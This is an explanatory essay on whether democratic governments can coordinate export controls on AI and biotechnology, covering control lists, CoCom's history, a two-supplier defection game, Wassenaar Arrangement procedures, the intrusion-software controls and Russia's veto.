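# Can democratic governments agree common controls on the spread of AI and biotechnology?

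## What is to be controlled, and which governments would control it

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or knowledge leave the country. Governments apply them mostly to arms and to dual-use technology, which has civilian uses but can also be used in weapons or to cause other serious harm. Western states have coordinated their controls since 1949, when the United States, Britain and France conceived CoCom, a Cold War committee that kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members dissolved it in 1994. Four informal groups of supplier states now agree lists of sensitive items, with each group covering one field: nuclear goods, chemical and biological goods, missiles, or conventional arms and related technology.

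AI and biotechnology do not fit this arrangement well, because much of what makes them dangerous is information, the civilian market for both is very large, and China is a major supplier as well as the main target of American controls.

### The basic terms

US and EU legal definitions of dual-use differ slightly. US law covers items that have both civilian applications and "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications" (quoted in Casey's 2023 report for the US Congress, *Export Controls—International Coordination*). The EUR-Lex summary of the EU regulation mentions only civil and military purposes. The German Marshall Fund's *National Security Challenges*, testimony to the US Senate from about the start of 2024, gives an example from each field: computing capacity that runs a language model can also run drone swarms or the surveillance of a whole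 society, and genetic engineering that might yield a cancer therapy might also yield a pandemic pathogen.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. It occurs when a criminal gang obtains a stolen copy of a model skilled at hacking, or when a government acquires the strains and equipment for its first biological weapon.

Export controls work through licences. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the tools for making them. In biotechnology, the EU has required a licence since November 2025 to export certain peptide synthesizers, machines that assemble short chains of the building blocks of proteins. EU exporters must tell their national authority who will use the item, where and for what, and keep records for five years. Sending a file abroad electronically counts as exporting. EU-wide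 general authorisations give advance approval for many exports to close partners, such as Japan and the United States.

A control list sets out which items need an export licence and defines them by technical thresholds. One list can cover both AI and biotechnology. The EU's November 2025 update added lithography equipment, advanced computing circuits and peptide synthesizers, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Unlisted items can also need a licence if the exporter's customer intends to use them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

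A control is plurilateral when a small group of like-minded states adopts it in parallel, outside the established groups. The Netherlands and Japan did this when they introduced chip-related controls similar to the American ones. A biological equivalent would be a few supplier states agreeing to license a type of design software without waiting for the Australia Group, the body that lists chemical and biological items. "Multilateral" now tends to mean a body that is open to many states with differing interests. Casey points out that this usage is recent. CoCom's full name was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, but specialists today would call it plurilateral.

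Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that governments or companies endorse without being legally bound. The declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, is one example. In biotechnology, member companies of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium check orders for synthetic DNA under a common protocol.

### From machines to know-how

An AI system such as a chatbot is the product of a long supply chain. Specialised machines, including the lithography tools that print circuits onto silicon, make advanced chips. Thousands of these chips, working together in a data centre, train a model. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model and alter it. Many customers never hold the file and instead use hosted access, sending requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers and receiving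 answers. Every stage requires know-how, from maintaining the machines to training the model.

Work in biology follows a less fixed order. Pathogens exist in laboratory collections and in nature, and companies make synthetic DNA from sequences that customers supply. Working with either requires equipment and practical skill, and increasingly uses genetic data and software that predicts or designs biological molecules.

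| Item | Form | Where a government could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Physical, with few makers | At sale, shipment and servicing |
| Chips | Physical, but small and easy to smuggle | At sale and shipment, and at data centres that rent them out |
| Model weights | A file that anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost | Before release or theft |
| Access to a hosted model | A service | At any time, through the company that runs it |
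| AI know-how | Documents and people's skill | At publication, hiring and technical assistance |
| Pathogens | Physical, but able to multiply | At laboratories, culture collections and borders |
| Biological equipment | Physical, with many ordinary buyers | At sale and shipment |
| Synthetic DNA | Physical, made from a copyable sequence | When the customer places the order |
| Design software and biological data | Files, sometimes behind a hosted service | Before release, or through the host |
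| Biological know-how | Documents and laboratory skill | At publication, training and technical assistance |

How long a refusal to supply an item remains effective depends largely on the item's form. A government that blocks the sale of a lithography machine can also block later sales and spare parts. Refusing access to model weights works only until the first copy gets out, because nobody can recall a file from every computer that has it. Controls on weights therefore have to work at the company that holds them, through its security and its decision whether to publish. Hosted access is easier to manage than machines or weights, because the weights stay with the provider, which can cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous.

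Know-how is harder to classify because the written part can be copied as easily as any file, while the part that consists of practice spreads only as fast as people can learn it. Export law has nonetheless long treated know-how as a separate item. J. Fred Bucy, then president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, wrote in 1977 that technology is the specific knowledge needed to design and make a product, not the product itself.

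Even physical objects can be hard to control. The German Marshall Fund testimony calls hardware the most straightforward input to control, but it lists leaks in the chip controls: smuggling networks, technical workarounds, and customers who rent equivalent processing power through the cloud. It says the prospects for controls on biotechnology look difficult, because China's biomanufacturing industry is so developed and the United States depends on it so heavily for pharmaceutical ingredients. How easily governments can control an object depends on who else makes it, so a machine that only one allied firm can build is easier to restrict than a bioreactor.

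Policy discussions put AI and biotechnology together partly because neither has a clear line between safe and dangerous use. Uranium becomes a weapons concern above a certain level of enrichment, which an inspector can measure. The German Marshall Fund testimony likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have no such level. Control lists do set numerical limits for chips and laboratory machines, but these limits cover only what an item can do, not how a buyer will use it, so licensing officers also ask about end-users. The two fields also overlap. Software that designs proteins is often an AI model, trained on biological data and run on the same kinds of chips, so a rule about models or chips may also be a rule about biology.

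### Rivals, terrorists and careless users

Governments restrict these technologies to deny a rival state a military or economic advantage, and to keep terrorists, criminals and careless users from causing a catastrophe. Official texts often combine these aims. Ten Pax Silica governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). Its single definition of sensitive technologies covers both items that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, and items whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant risks to the signatories' security. The definition includes a chipmaking machine, and might also include an AI model that a lone extremist could abuse.

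Which governments need to take part depends on the reason for the controls. To keep advanced chipmaking out of China, the United States needs the cooperation of the few countries that make the machines and their parts. The Netherlands and Japan were essential. Germany mattered too, because its firms Zeiss and Trumpf supply the Dutch lithography company ASML. At the time of the Senate testimony, Germany had not adopted similar controls. China would be excluded from this group because it is the target of the controls.

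To keep dangerous DNA from terrorists, however, other governments would want China's government as a partner. A buyer whom every American and European company turns away can try a supplier elsewhere, so a Chinese company that checks its customers protects Americans as well as Chinese. Export licences are also only part of the answer, since a careless researcher or a terrorist who buys at home sends nothing across a border.

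This difference explains some of the disagreement over whether the older export controls still work. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, holds that the four supplier groups draw legitimacy from lists that single out no country, and that controls aimed at particular rivals weaken that legitimacy. The German Marshall Fund testimony regards tools from that era as outdated because China's policy of military-civil fusion makes any promise of civilian use hard to trust. Under that policy, China deliberately shares talent and technology between its civilian industry and its armed forces. Both views can be right, because a list that singles out no country is a sound basis for working with China against terrorism but a poor means of slowing China's army.

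The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* already makes export control a legal duty for weapons of mass destruction. The Council adopted it unanimously, with China and Russia voting in favour, and it binds all UN members, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains. Every state must maintain effective controls on the export, transit, re-export and end-users of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and must penalise violations. Within their borders, states must also account for these materials, protect them physically, and outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire the weapons. A Council committee monitors how states carry out these duties, and its mandate runs until 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

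The resolution has no control list of its own. It defines "related materials" as those that could be used to design, make or use the weapons and that a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national list already covers. This includes biological equipment on the Australia Group's list, but not a general-purpose language model that appears on no list, even if it can explain a great deal of virology. The resolution also does not oblige anyone to withhold chips from a rival's conventional forces.

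### The candidate groups

Several existing groups already agree controls or could do so. The table gives their membership. The figures for the four supplier groups, usually called the multilateral regimes, come from *Multilateral export controls* by the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid.

| Group | Members | China, Russia and other non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States | None |
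| European Union | 27 states | None; democracy is a condition of entry |
| NATO | 32 states in Europe and North America | Neither China nor Russia; Turkey's democratic standing is in dispute |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | 48 states | China and Russia |
| Australia Group (1985), for chemical and biological items | 42 states and the EU | Neither China nor Russia |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 35 states | Russia |
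| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), for conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 states | Russia |
| Pax Silica (2025), for AI supply chains | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, among others |

The EU is the only one of these groups that can make law for its members, and its common control list binds all 27. The G7 and NATO have no control lists, and the G7 does not include the Netherlands or South Korea, which any agreement on chips would need. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a full member of any of the groups, though it has taken part in Pax Silica as an observer.

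The four regimes are informal and decide by consensus, so one member can block an addition to a control list or a new applicant. China kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, although India belongs to the other three. China applied to those three in the 2000s. SIPRI reports that its applications stalled because members had doubts about its record on proliferation, and that Beijing then lost interest.

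Seven countries founded Pax Silica in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, counted 25 signatories eight months later, including the EU, for which the European Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Qatar and the Emirates, monarchies whose rulers do not answer to voters, also signed the San Francisco Declaration, so even the coalition closest to the AI supply chain is more a group of states with shared interests than a club of democracies. Diplomats call such governments "like-minded", which does not necessarily mean democratic.

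The United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and most EU countries form a narrower core that belongs to all four regimes. They consult informally, often on the margins of regime meetings, but the Elcano Royal Institute found that they had no formal mechanism of their own for coordinating controls and proposed that they create one. According to the institute, the Australia Group works more efficiently than the other regimes because strategic competitors never joined, but this also means that China and Russia can sell many of the items on its list without following its rules. This suggests that a mechanism limited to the core countries would have the same advantage and the same weakness.

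## Why a group of suppliers must act together, and why members defect

The case for allied export controls rests on four premises: few countries supply the item, one supplier outside the group can undermine the controls, common rules put competing firms on an equal footing, and a small group agrees faster than a large one. These premises hold for some goods but not others. Even where they hold, each member has a reason to let its own firms keep selling while the other members refuse to sell.

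### How much a refusal denies

Advanced chips have few suppliers. Park points out in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that allied firms make essential memory chips as well as chipmaking machines. Ordinary biological equipment, such as bioreactors, has many suppliers. A supplier's government must also have the legal power to refuse a sale, which CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, treated as a separate question when it examined which countries could copy American controls.

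A short list of suppliers also tends to grow. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares Cold War controls with today's, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) recount how American officials made side deals with neutral Sweden and Switzerland, both important suppliers, and later with Austria, Finland and South Korea as the technology spread.

The harm that outsiders do depends on how much they can sell:

share of demand denied = max(0, demand − outside supply) ÷ demand

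Outside supply is everything the buyer can obtain despite the group, whether from foreign firms, smugglers or its own factories. The "max" makes the result zero when outside supply exceeds what the buyer wants.

Suppose a country wants 100 machines and can get 40 from outside the group, so the group's control denies it 60%. The country then invests in its own industry, and supply from outside the group rises to 90. The same control now denies it only 10%, although no member has broken the agreement.

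A supplier outside the group can undo its controls only if it can meet a large share of demand. If buyers want 100 machines and the outsider can build 5, 95% of demand goes unmet. When a member defects, its capacity adds to the outside supply. If outsiders can already supply 40 machines and a member able to build 30 starts selling, the share of demand left unmet falls from 60% to 30%.

Some evidence suggests that buyers do respond by investing. Liu, Liu and colleagues, economists at Fudan, MIT and Harvard, found that after export controls, suppliers of the restricted products in the sanctioned economy more than quadrupled their related patent applications. These applications suggest where firms are putting their effort, though they don't show that the firms can build a working machine.

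The formula ignores price and quality. As Casey notes, a control that denies the buyer nothing can still make the buyer pay more. If each of the 90 outside machines does only half the work of a controlled one, the 90 are equivalent to 45 controlled machines, and the control still denies the buyer 55% of what it wanted.

### Equal rules and unequal costs

When one country restricts exports alone, its firms lose sales, while the buyer may lose nothing. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues estimate that export controls reduced the stock-market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion. Those suppliers' profits and employment also fell, and banks lent them less.

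The satellite industry is the usual example used to warn against one country imposing controls alone. Lind and Mastanduno report that American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, after strict US controls encouraged foreign firms to design American parts out of their products. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, reports a steeper fall for commercial satellites, from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Some analysts dispute how much of the decline the controls caused.

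The losses look small for the economy as a whole. In 2000, a Congressional Research Service survey of studies put the direct cost at between 0.007% and 0.2% of American GDP. That range may now be too low, because the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau. But the losses fall on a few firms, which gives those firms a strong reason to lobby.

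A common rule would spare those firms from losing customers to allied competitors. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* makes this argument for chipmaking machines, where American, Japanese and Dutch companies would all face the same licensing and compliance standards. The cost would still vary, since a company that sells 40% of its output to the target country gives up far more than one that sells 5%. Early Cold War restraint cost the United States fairly little. Its exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million a year in 1947 to under $10 million in 1952, but its economy depended less on exports than Western Europe's did.

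Membership may have offsetting benefits. *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (2026) found that between 1965 and 2010 countries in the same regime traded considerably more with each other than non-members did, by a margin comparable to the effect of a preferential trade agreement. Part of the difference might be because countries on good terms are more likely both to join a regime together and to trade.

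Small groups have sometimes agreed quickly. Nine governments had agreed the first CoCom lists by January 1950, and CoCom never had more than 17 members, fewer than half as many as today's Wassenaar Arrangement. But small size does not help when members want different things. At the Versailles economic summit of 1982, a handful of Western leaders failed to reach a lasting consensus on trade with the Soviet Union, and the US government soon tried to impose its own rules on the other countries' companies.

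### A game with two suppliers

Illustrative numbers make the temptation to defect easier to see. Suppose suppliers A and B each choose whether to sell to a rival or restrict sales. If both sell, each scores zero. Restricting costs a supplier 4 in lost sales. If both restrict, the rival goes without, and each supplier gains 10 in security, for a net gain of 6.

If only one supplier restricts sales, the rival pays more and waits longer, which is worth just 1 to each supplier. The supplier that restricted nets −3 (1 − 4), while the one that sold gains 3 in extra sales and nets 4 (1 + 3).

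| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A 6, B 6 | A −3, B 4 |
| **A sells** | A 4, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

If a supplier expects the other to restrict, it should restrict too, since that yields 6 and selling yields 4. It should sell if it expects the other to sell, because restricting would then yield −3 instead of 0. Each therefore restricts only if it trusts the other to do so, which with these numbers means believing the other is more than 60% likely to restrict. If p is that likelihood, the expected payoff from restricting, 6p − 3(1 − p), equals the expected payoff from selling, 4p, when p is 60%.

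Now suppose B lives further from the rival and feels less threatened. It values joint denial at only 5 and lone denial at 0.5. If A restricts, B nets 1 by restricting (5 − 4) and 3.5 by selling (3 + 0.5), so B sells. B would also sell if A sold. A can foresee this and has no reason to restrict alone, so both sell and end at zero, although joint restraint would have given A 6 and B 1.

More trust does not solve this, because B would sell even if it were certain that A would restrict. If A pays B 3 to restrict, B nets 4, more than the 3.5 it gets by selling, and A still keeps 3. A penalty of 3 for selling also works, since it cuts B's return from selling to 0.5, below the 1 it gets by restricting. The penalty looks cheaper for A, provided that B believes it would be imposed and does not retaliate.

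### CoCom, 1950 to 1994

CoCom dealt with all these problems over 44 years. Its members were most of NATO, plus Japan and, from 1989, Australia. It met in Paris and was not founded on a treaty. Members agreed lists by consensus, then wrote them into their own laws. Britain and France led the first negotiations, partly because American officials thought other Europeans would follow a European lead more readily.

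CoCom's members never published its lists, and researchers later reconstructed them by comparing national lists. Secrecy let European governments avoid a fight with voters and parties that favoured trade with the East, and gave the Soviet Union less to retaliate against. Even CoCom's existence was secret until 1953, when the US government disclosed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were doing too little.

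Committee members were much less secretive with each other. Each government learned what the others were willing to embargo, so it had less reason to fear that another member was quietly taking its customers. A member also could not license a sale that another member had refused. To sell the most sensitive items to a communist country, a member had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. The United States' partners noticed that it asked for the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes.

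Congress added the kind of penalty described in the two-supplier game. Under the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, or Battle Act, a country that let embargoed goods through to the Soviet bloc could lose American military, economic and financial aid. Western Europe was still rebuilding at the time.

Accounts differ on how much of the cooperation was voluntary. In 1953 the American foreign-aid agency told Congress that the controls had not been forced on other countries. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) attributed the cooperation to American "persuasion and pressure". The agency had an interest in presenting the allies as willing, but the British and French initiative of 1949 suggests that it was at least partly right.

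CoCom's members agreed most readily when they were most afraid. The Korean War and the Soviet atomic bomb led them to adopt a broad embargo. A sister committee, ChinCom, applied stricter rules to China than CoCom applied to the Soviet Union, until CoCom absorbed it in 1957 (Jamestown Foundation, 2023). By the mid-1950s the Europeans were pressing for shorter lists, and for most of its remaining years CoCom controlled goods with a clear military purpose. Lind and Mastanduno judge that these narrower controls worked reasonably well in the 1960s.

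Discipline weakened in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved. There were thousands of exceptions each year. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. As the Americans asked for more exceptions, the other members did too, and some bypassed the committee.

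The US government then tried to compel its allies to cooperate. European firms were helping to build a gas pipeline from Siberia, and after Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to companies in allied countries. European governments told their firms to ignore the order and honour their contracts, and Margaret Thatcher complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The sanctions barely affected the Soviet Union. Penalising companies might have swayed one isolated government, but it had little effect on several large allies acting together.

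CoCom's best-known scandal came to light in 1987. American analysts found that Soviet submarines had become much quieter, and investigators traced their new propellers to computer-controlled milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm. The equipment, worth about $17 million, had gone to a Leningrad shipyard.

Toshiba at first turned the Soviet buyers away, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. In the same way, a supplier in the game switches to selling once it expects the other to sell. The French government argued that the French machines were only slightly above the permitted limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. Foreign Affairs' *The Return of Export Controls* (2023) adds that Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and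 Britain since the early 1970s to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000, at a time when the company's annual revenues were $17 billion.

The damage to Western security is hard to price. Merton traces an estimate of $30 billion to the exaggerated assumption that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. They closed it on 31 March 1994.

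### What CoCom achieved

Most historians claim only that CoCom slowed the Soviet armed forces down. Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint, and Lind and Mastanduno treat his study of Soviet technology imports as authoritative. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort and so was judging his own office's work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

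US government estimates from the 1980s disagree even on the size of the lead over the Soviet Union. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry 8–9 years behind in 1986. It called export controls only "possibly" a cause of the lag and put more of the blame on Soviet management.

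Many other observers blamed the Soviet economy too. Factory managers had output quotas to meet and gained little by installing unfamiliar equipment. Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. An embargo that lets machines through will look more effective than it is if the buyer cannot make good use of them.

*Minding the Gap*, Cappiello's 2010 master's thesis on computer exports, gives the controls a larger role. It argues that they changed Soviet policy as well as Soviet supplies, and that policies on both sides widened the technology gap far more than anyone had expected. This could be true even if the Soviet economy was also badly run, because the embargo may have pushed planners towards copying Western designs that were out of date by the time they had finished. The embargo's separate effect remains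 uncertain because there is no Cold War without it to compare.

The Soviet Union also got Western technology through espionage, perhaps more than it got through members' defection. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence operations accounted for about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Even if every member of the committee had kept to the controls, a thousand KGB officers would still have been looking for ways round them.

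### Compensating allies

Lind and Mastanduno argue that an embargo on China starts from a worse position than CoCom did. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the country they were restricting. South Korea and Taiwan now worry about provoking China, while Germany and the Netherlands face no direct threat from it. More suppliers therefore resemble B in the game.

Restraint also costs suppliers more than it did under CoCom. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals such as gallium and germanium. Trust is also harder to build because the US government negotiates with allies one at a time. Chinese firms have stocked up on equipment after the US announced a control and before its allies adopted their own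 versions.

Park argues that the United States should acknowledge the uneven costs its controls impose on allies and offset them. For example, when the US government persuaded Japan in 2023 to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment, politicians and executives in Tokyo worried about provoking China and hurting firms with many Chinese customers. Compensation does little, though, for an ally that expects the United States to start selling to China itself. Park warns that reports of a dispute within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia's chips to China made allies less sure that Washington would hold to its own policy.

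Some ways of compensating allies for joining export controls weaken the controls. The Biden administration let Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC keep supplying their own factories in China with restricted technology below the most advanced level. This spared allied firms a large loss, but it somewhat weakened the controls by letting more technology reach China. Better access to the American market, which a US–Taiwan trade agreement offers in exchange for aligned export controls, does not have this drawback. Some members of Congress would rather penalize countries that do not align their controls, through the proposed MATCH Act, a modern counterpart of the Battle Act.

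Compensation seems a better tool than threats for allies that would lose a lot from controls and are only modestly afraid of China. The pipeline dispute shows that such governments can defy threats. The Battle Act relied on the threat of withdrawing American aid, which has no obvious equivalent today for a country as rich as the Netherlands.

### Racing to deregulate

Governments can also undercut each other over safety rules at home. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. On this view, a country that burdens its developers will fall behind a rival that does not, and its safety rules will then have little influence.

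Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that this reasoning leaves every country less safe. Abiri says the reasoning depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the extra speed makes a country more secure.

Abiri disputes that a lead in AI would last, citing figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrinking from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri also disputes the supposed cost of rules, arguing that clear ones reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. The security dangers cross borders. Weaker oversight would at first leave cyberattacks and disinformation unchecked, then make it easier for small groups to acquire biological weapons, and eventually encourage companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

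The claim about security is the strongest of the three, because a pathogen designed with a badly guarded model also threatens the country that built the model. The claim about cost is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and a rule that delays the release of a model may work quite differently from a limit on exhaust fumes.

If safety rules impose almost no burden, each country gains by adopting them even if others don't, and racing is a mistake. If the burden is heavy, a country that adopts them alone can fall behind, so it needs some assurance that others, including rivals it does not trust, will adopt them too. The gap between rivals is also closing quickly, which creates a difficulty for export controls, since denying a rival something it can match within months achieves little.

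### Plans for a technology alliance

Several proposals would create a permanent group for cooperation among allies. The most detailed is *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed ten democracies as founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. The EU would join without a vote, and India might join later.

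The alliance would have no treaty and would decide by consensus, at least at first. Leaders would meet once a year and senior officials every quarter. One priority was to align controls on selling chipmaking machines to China. Another was to form a consortium to build chip factories, at $10–20 billion each, which could have given members something in return for lost sales. Taiwan was not on the list, despite its importance in chipmaking.

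The idea gained support in 2022. The Atlantic Council proposed a democratic technology alliance. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein called for a successor to CoCom, encouraged by how quickly the United States and 37 other countries had agreed controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Alan Estevez, who ran the US export-control agency, backed adding a fifth regime to the existing four.

Governments have carried out parts of these plans without creating the alliance. The Dutch and Japanese chip controls came out of separate talks with the United States, and Pax Silica, which is not limited to democracies, addresses supply chains. In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced the STRIDE Act, a bill that would require the State Department to seek common chip controls with allies.

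Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal body. They expect it to force countries to choose openly between the United States and China, and think South Korea, for one, might decline to join. The US government would then be tempted to punish countries that stayed out, as it did over the pipeline. Just Security's article argues for a formal body. In April 2026, China adopted regulations that allow it to forbid companies in China from obeying foreign laws that reach improperly beyond their borders. A Dutch company that followed Dutch law, under rules its own government had helped to write, would give Beijing less of a legal pretext. That might protect the company in a legal dispute, but it would not stop China from cutting off the minerals.

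## How shared control lists are agreed, and how the Wassenaar Arrangement stalled

Governments already have the Wassenaar Arrangement for agreeing common controls on chips, computers and similar goods. Founded by 33 states to replace CoCom, it has members that include Russia and Ukraine, who agree one list of arms and one of dual-use items. Since 2022 Russia has blocked major additions to the dual-use list, and many other members have responded by adopting similar controls separately.

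### From proposal to licence

Suppose the Dutch government wants to list a new machine for inspecting the masks that carry a chip's circuit pattern. Its officials would first fill in a form with thirteen sections, according to *Revising export control lists* (2018), which describes a procedure that seems to date from the early 2010s. They would propose a wording, justify it on technical grounds, and say whether the machine is important to a military capability, whether buyers can get it from countries outside the group, whether governments can control it in practice, and whether another regime already controls it. Proposals to add items usually come from governments, often defence ministries, while companies are often behind proposals to remove them. Officials probably drop some ideas before proposing them, because they first consider whether a similar proposal has failed and how other countries'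 industries will react.

Governments upload their proposals, about 60 in a typical year, to a secure system in early March. Technical experts from the member states meet for two weeks in June to consider them, and finish by polling each state on its position. They settle some proposals quickly. For the rest, smaller working groups spend the summer looking for a technical property, and a value for it, that every government can accept. The experts meet again in the autumn and either approve the text, drop it or postpone it for a year. An unwritten rule limits each proposal to three years of discussion, after which its sponsor must withdraw and rewrite it.

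Approved texts go to the plenary, the annual meeting in December where all 42 members decide by consensus. Any member could stop the Dutch proposal by objecting, even for reasons unrelated to the machine. Several states have vetoed every change in a given year to make a broader political point.

An agreed entry on the common list has no effect until governments write it into national law. Some apply new entries at once, while others take almost a year to add them to their own lists. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* says adding a new technology to the common list can take up to three years.

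Each government then decides for itself which sales to license. If the Dutch refuse to sell the machine to a particular buyer, another member may still sell that buyer a similar one. According to the Arms Control Association, members are asked only to report an approval within 60 days if the sale is "essentially identical" to one that another member refused in the past three years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Wassenaar has no equivalent of CoCom's rule against such undercutting. This leaves firms exposed to the kind of competition that drew Toshiba into the Soviet market.

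An entry can also pass every stage and still be out of date. CoCom eventually defined a controlled computer by its "composite theoretical performance", a measure that officials had invented for the purpose and no manufacturer used. Wassenaar inherited this measure. A new limit took about two years to get from proposal to national law. In the 1990s computer performance could double in that time, so delegates had to guess how fast the market would move. Then networks let people combine many ordinary computers into a supercomputer, which made limits on single machines largely ineffective.

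### Hacking tools as a test of software controls

Software proved even harder to define. After the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, it emerged that repressive governments were using commercial Western software to spy on dissidents. Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that Britain and France negotiated two additions to the dual-use list in 2013, one covering systems for monitoring internet traffic and the other covering tools connected with "intrusion software".

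The text defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract data or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the products used to deliver and command it, but not the software itself. These products included the toolkit that the company Hacking Team sold to police forces and intelligence agencies.

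In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the new entries into American law, and it received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said that the entries covered far more than their drafters had intended, that companies would need licences for many harmless transactions, and that the control on development technology could cripple security research.

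The objections had a technical basis. Researchers often demonstrate a security flaw by writing code that exploits it, and share that code so that others can fix the flaw. The code may be indistinguishable from an attacker's if judged only by what it does. The security firms Symantec and FireEye pointed out that some ordinary security products also hook into other programs and modify them. The department's own explanation suggested that a researcher might need a licence to send an exploit abroad, or even to share one with a foreign colleague.

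The US government could not correct the shared text alone, because changing an entry takes the same consensus as creating one. In December 2016 its negotiators failed to persuade the other 40 members to narrow the wording, but they succeeded a year later. The revised text covers tools specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower group than before. It leaves out products that only provide basic software updates, and it exempts technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

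The American rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to International Trade Insights (2022), more than eight years after Wassenaar's members agreed the original entries. The EU had listed intrusion software since 2015. The American rule lets exporters send the tools to most countries without an individual licence. This exception does not cover most government buyers in countries of concern, or any sale where the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's permission. The controls do not cover published software.

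The listing had some effect on sellers. Just Security reported that VUPEN, which sold exploits for previously unknown software flaws, announced it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. Reports that European companies had sold spyware to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU adopted the entry, although some of those sales may have predated it.

Governments can therefore list software, but a definition based on what code does is likely to restrict defenders as well as attackers. The exemptions that solved much of this problem depend on why someone is sending the code, which a licensing officer cannot tell from the code itself.

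### Russia's veto

Consensus became harder to reach after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that Russia has used its membership of three of the four regimes to veto new entries on their lists, and that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since that year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that members had reached no consensus on quantum computers, for example, by the 2024 plenary.

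Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders rarely learn who objected to what. Even the European Commission, in a January 2024 white paper, referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. The other members cannot expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and creating one would need Russia's agreement.

Russia has not blocked every change. NTI lists new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022, and updated controls on intrusion software in 2024. At the plenary in Vienna on 3–4 December 2025, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued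 by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not mention quantum computers, advanced chips or AI.

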